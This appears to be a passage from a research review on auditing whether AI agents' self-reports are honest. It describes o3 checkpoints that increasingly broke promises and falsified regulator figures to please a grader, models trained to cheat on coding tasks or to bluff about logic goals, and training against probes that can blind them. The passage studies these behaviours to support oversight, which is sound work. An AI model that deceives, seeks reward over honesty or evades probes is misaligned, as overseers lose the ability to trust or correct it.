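The grader's preference has to conflict with the users' preference. A model that learns only that the grader rewards comprehensions may infer that users want them too, and write them to help users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model that was trained to please OpenAI's leadership and then learned of a fictional EU law favouring comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and it adopted comprehensions.

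Højmark's team applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict was between two of those other parties.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't complete the task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

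| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A promise reports what the agent intends to do, and late in training, the truth of that report depended heavily on what the model thought the grader wanted. The model made the same promise in both cases, but whether it kept the promise varied. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures for a regulator, is closer to a distorted report. Late in training, how often the model falsified the figures also depended far more on its beliefs about the grader than it had early on.

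There is reasonable evidence that the method measures what it should. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership, and the method identified the right target for all three on short Python tasks. On three other coding tests, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For one, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, a weaker cheater, the gap was 15 points with the training and 2 without it.

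A negative result is much harder to interpret. The grader's preferences may not influence the model, or the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task, which happened often in some of the tests. Højmark's team had to revise the documents and the training procedure many times before the method worked reliably. The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run.

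Even a perfect version of this test would miss some misreports. A policy gradient can train the van to add 0.1 to every report without the network representing dispatchers, graders or rewards. The van would then keep adding 0.1 whatever it learned about its grader. To detect such a habit, developers would have to compare copies trained under different rewards.

### Changing the report and watching the action

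If a report states what the agent is acting on, changing the report should sometimes change the action. Zabounidis and colleagues built their tag-playing robots so that an expert can overwrite any concept while the robot is operating. If a robot fails to detect that an opponent is close enough to tag, the expert can correct that concept, and the rest of the policy receives the corrected value. They used such corrections to reduce the errors that appeared when policies trained in simulation controlled real robots.

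A report may be accurate even if changing it has no effect on what the agent does. The report may come from a side head, which the policy never reads. The policy may get the same information another way, through other concepts or a residual channel. Zabounidis and colleagues expect corrections to work less well as that channel gets wider, because nobody can correct the errors inside it. The same action may also be right for both the original and the edited report. If the van takes the motorway whenever its chance is above 0.5, changing the report from 0.9 to 0.6 will make no difference. The auditor should therefore try edits large enough to change which action is right, and look at the probability of each action as well as the action the agent takes.

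If the agent's action stays the same when an auditor changes the report, this shows only that the decision didn't depend on that report over the range the auditor tried. The result is still useful because people often read such a report as an explanation of what the agent is doing.

When the action does change, the policy is using the report, but perhaps not for its stated meaning. The van, for example, reports 0.72 in the rain and 0.68 when it is dry so that its policy can choose the right road. If the auditor rounds both numbers to 0.7 and the van starts choosing worse roads, the second digit carried information that the policy was using. In a written report, the auditor can run the same test by replacing "probably" with "likely". Comparing reports with outcomes would be a very slow way to find this code, because the auditor would have to know to split the trips by weather and would then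 need about 2,100 trips of each kind for an error of 0.02 to reach two standard errors.

The direction in which the behaviour changes also matters. Suppose the auditor lowers the reported chance given to the policy from 0.6 to 0.1. A van that is trying to be on time might choose a faster road. If it parks instead, it is changing its behaviour to make the report come true.

### Reading the network's internal state

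Editing a side head does nothing, and a language model's final verdict comes too late to influence its work. In these cases the auditor can compare the report with the network's internal state, usually by using a linear probe. A probe multiplies each number in one layer by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Developers choose the weights using cases whose answers they know, so that the score is high when a statement is true and low when false. They also choose a cutoff between high and low scores.

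Two ways to judge a probe are its accuracy at the cutoff and its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe to test whether their Datalog models had lost the ability to recognise underivable goals or had only stopped reporting them. They fitted it before reinforcement learning, when the model was still honest and the probe was 99 per cent accurate. Its input was the network's state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then applied it, without changing any weights, to ten models that had almost entirely stopped calling goals underivable. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99.

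However, the original cutoff no longer worked. With it, the probe classified 55 to 98 per cent of the underivable goals as derivable, much as the models themselves now did. The scores for these goals had risen past the cutoff but stayed below the scores for derivable goals. An auditor who relied on the old cutoff would have found that the probe mostly agreed with the false reports. To notice the problem, the auditor would need to have some cases with known answers, or at least look at the distribution of scores. In models that ended up honest, the original cutoff was still right 91 to 99.6 per cent of the time.

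Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represented the truth and had learned to bluff. The results support this, but leave some doubt about what the probe measured. Before reinforcement learning, the model's answers were nearly always true, so a probe fitted then could have picked up the truth, the answer the model was about to give, or a mixture of the two. The scores shifted as one would expect if the probe had at least partly picked up the planned answer. But the network clearly still held information that separated the two kinds of goal. The evidence comes from one three-billion-parameter model on an artificial logic task, and from a linear probe at a single position in the text. On harder problems, where the probe was only 90 per cent accurate to begin with, its AUROC in the dishonest models was between 0.90 and 0.95.

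A network may contain information that it doesn't use. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), image classifiers were trained to tell land birds from water birds on pictures in which every land bird stood on land and every water bird was by water. After ordinary training, accuracy was only 51.6 per cent on the worst combination of bird and background. Penalties for relying on the background raised this to at least 93 per cent. With three of the penalties, a probe fitted before training could still detect the background almost perfectly, even though the classifier had largely stopped using it. Similarly, a probe might find an accurate traffic estimate in the network of a van that drives by a different estimate. To find out which estimate guides the driving, the auditor would have to change the network's internal state and see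 whether the van responds.

Probes are also limited by their labels. If developers fit a probe only on cases that people can judge correctly, it may learn to read what a person would believe rather than what the agent believes. Christiano and colleagues found the same ambiguity in trained reporters.

A probe can also stop working if developers use it in training, because training can lower the probe's score without changing the behaviour, as Yudkowsky warned. A low score could then mean either that the model has improved or that the probe can no longer detect the behaviour. Developers who use a probe only to choose among finished models apply the same pressure, but more weakly.

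How much training against a probe damages its accuracy seems to depend on how its score enters training. Fel and colleagues trained a language model on puzzles that asked for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the researchers penalised the model when a probe detected that it was opening a forbidden file containing the exact number. The penalty almost eliminated the cheating. When the training signal could flow back through the probe's score, the probe's accuracy on a fixed set of recorded attempts fell from 98 to 57 per cent, where guessing would score 50. In versions that blocked this path, accuracy stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. A new probe fitted to the trained model was 97 to 98 per cent accurate in every version, so the model still contained the information. The experiment concerned a forbidden action rather than a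 self-report, but it suggests a precaution for both. Developers should keep some labelled cases for fitting new probes, and keep at least one probe out of training and model selection.

### Which test catches which distortion

The table shows how these tests apply to four problems: a constant shift, a shift that depends on the situation, leakage (a code hidden in the report), and behaviour that the agent has changed to make its report come true.

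| Problem | Compare with outcomes | Vary the incentive | Change the report | Probe the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Yes, with enough cases | Yes, if reward caused the shift | No | Only with a cutoff or scale checked on known cases |
| Shift that depends on the situation | Yes, if the auditor splits cases by what a high report earns | Yes, in the situations tested | No | Only with known cases from each situation |
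| Leakage | Rarely, because the code can be tiny | Only if reward caused the leakage | Yes, with edits that keep the meaning the same | Rarely, because the code can be tiny |
| Behaviour changed to fit the report | No, because the report is true | Yes, if the auditor also tracks outcomes | Yes, if the policy reads the report | No, because the report matches the belief |
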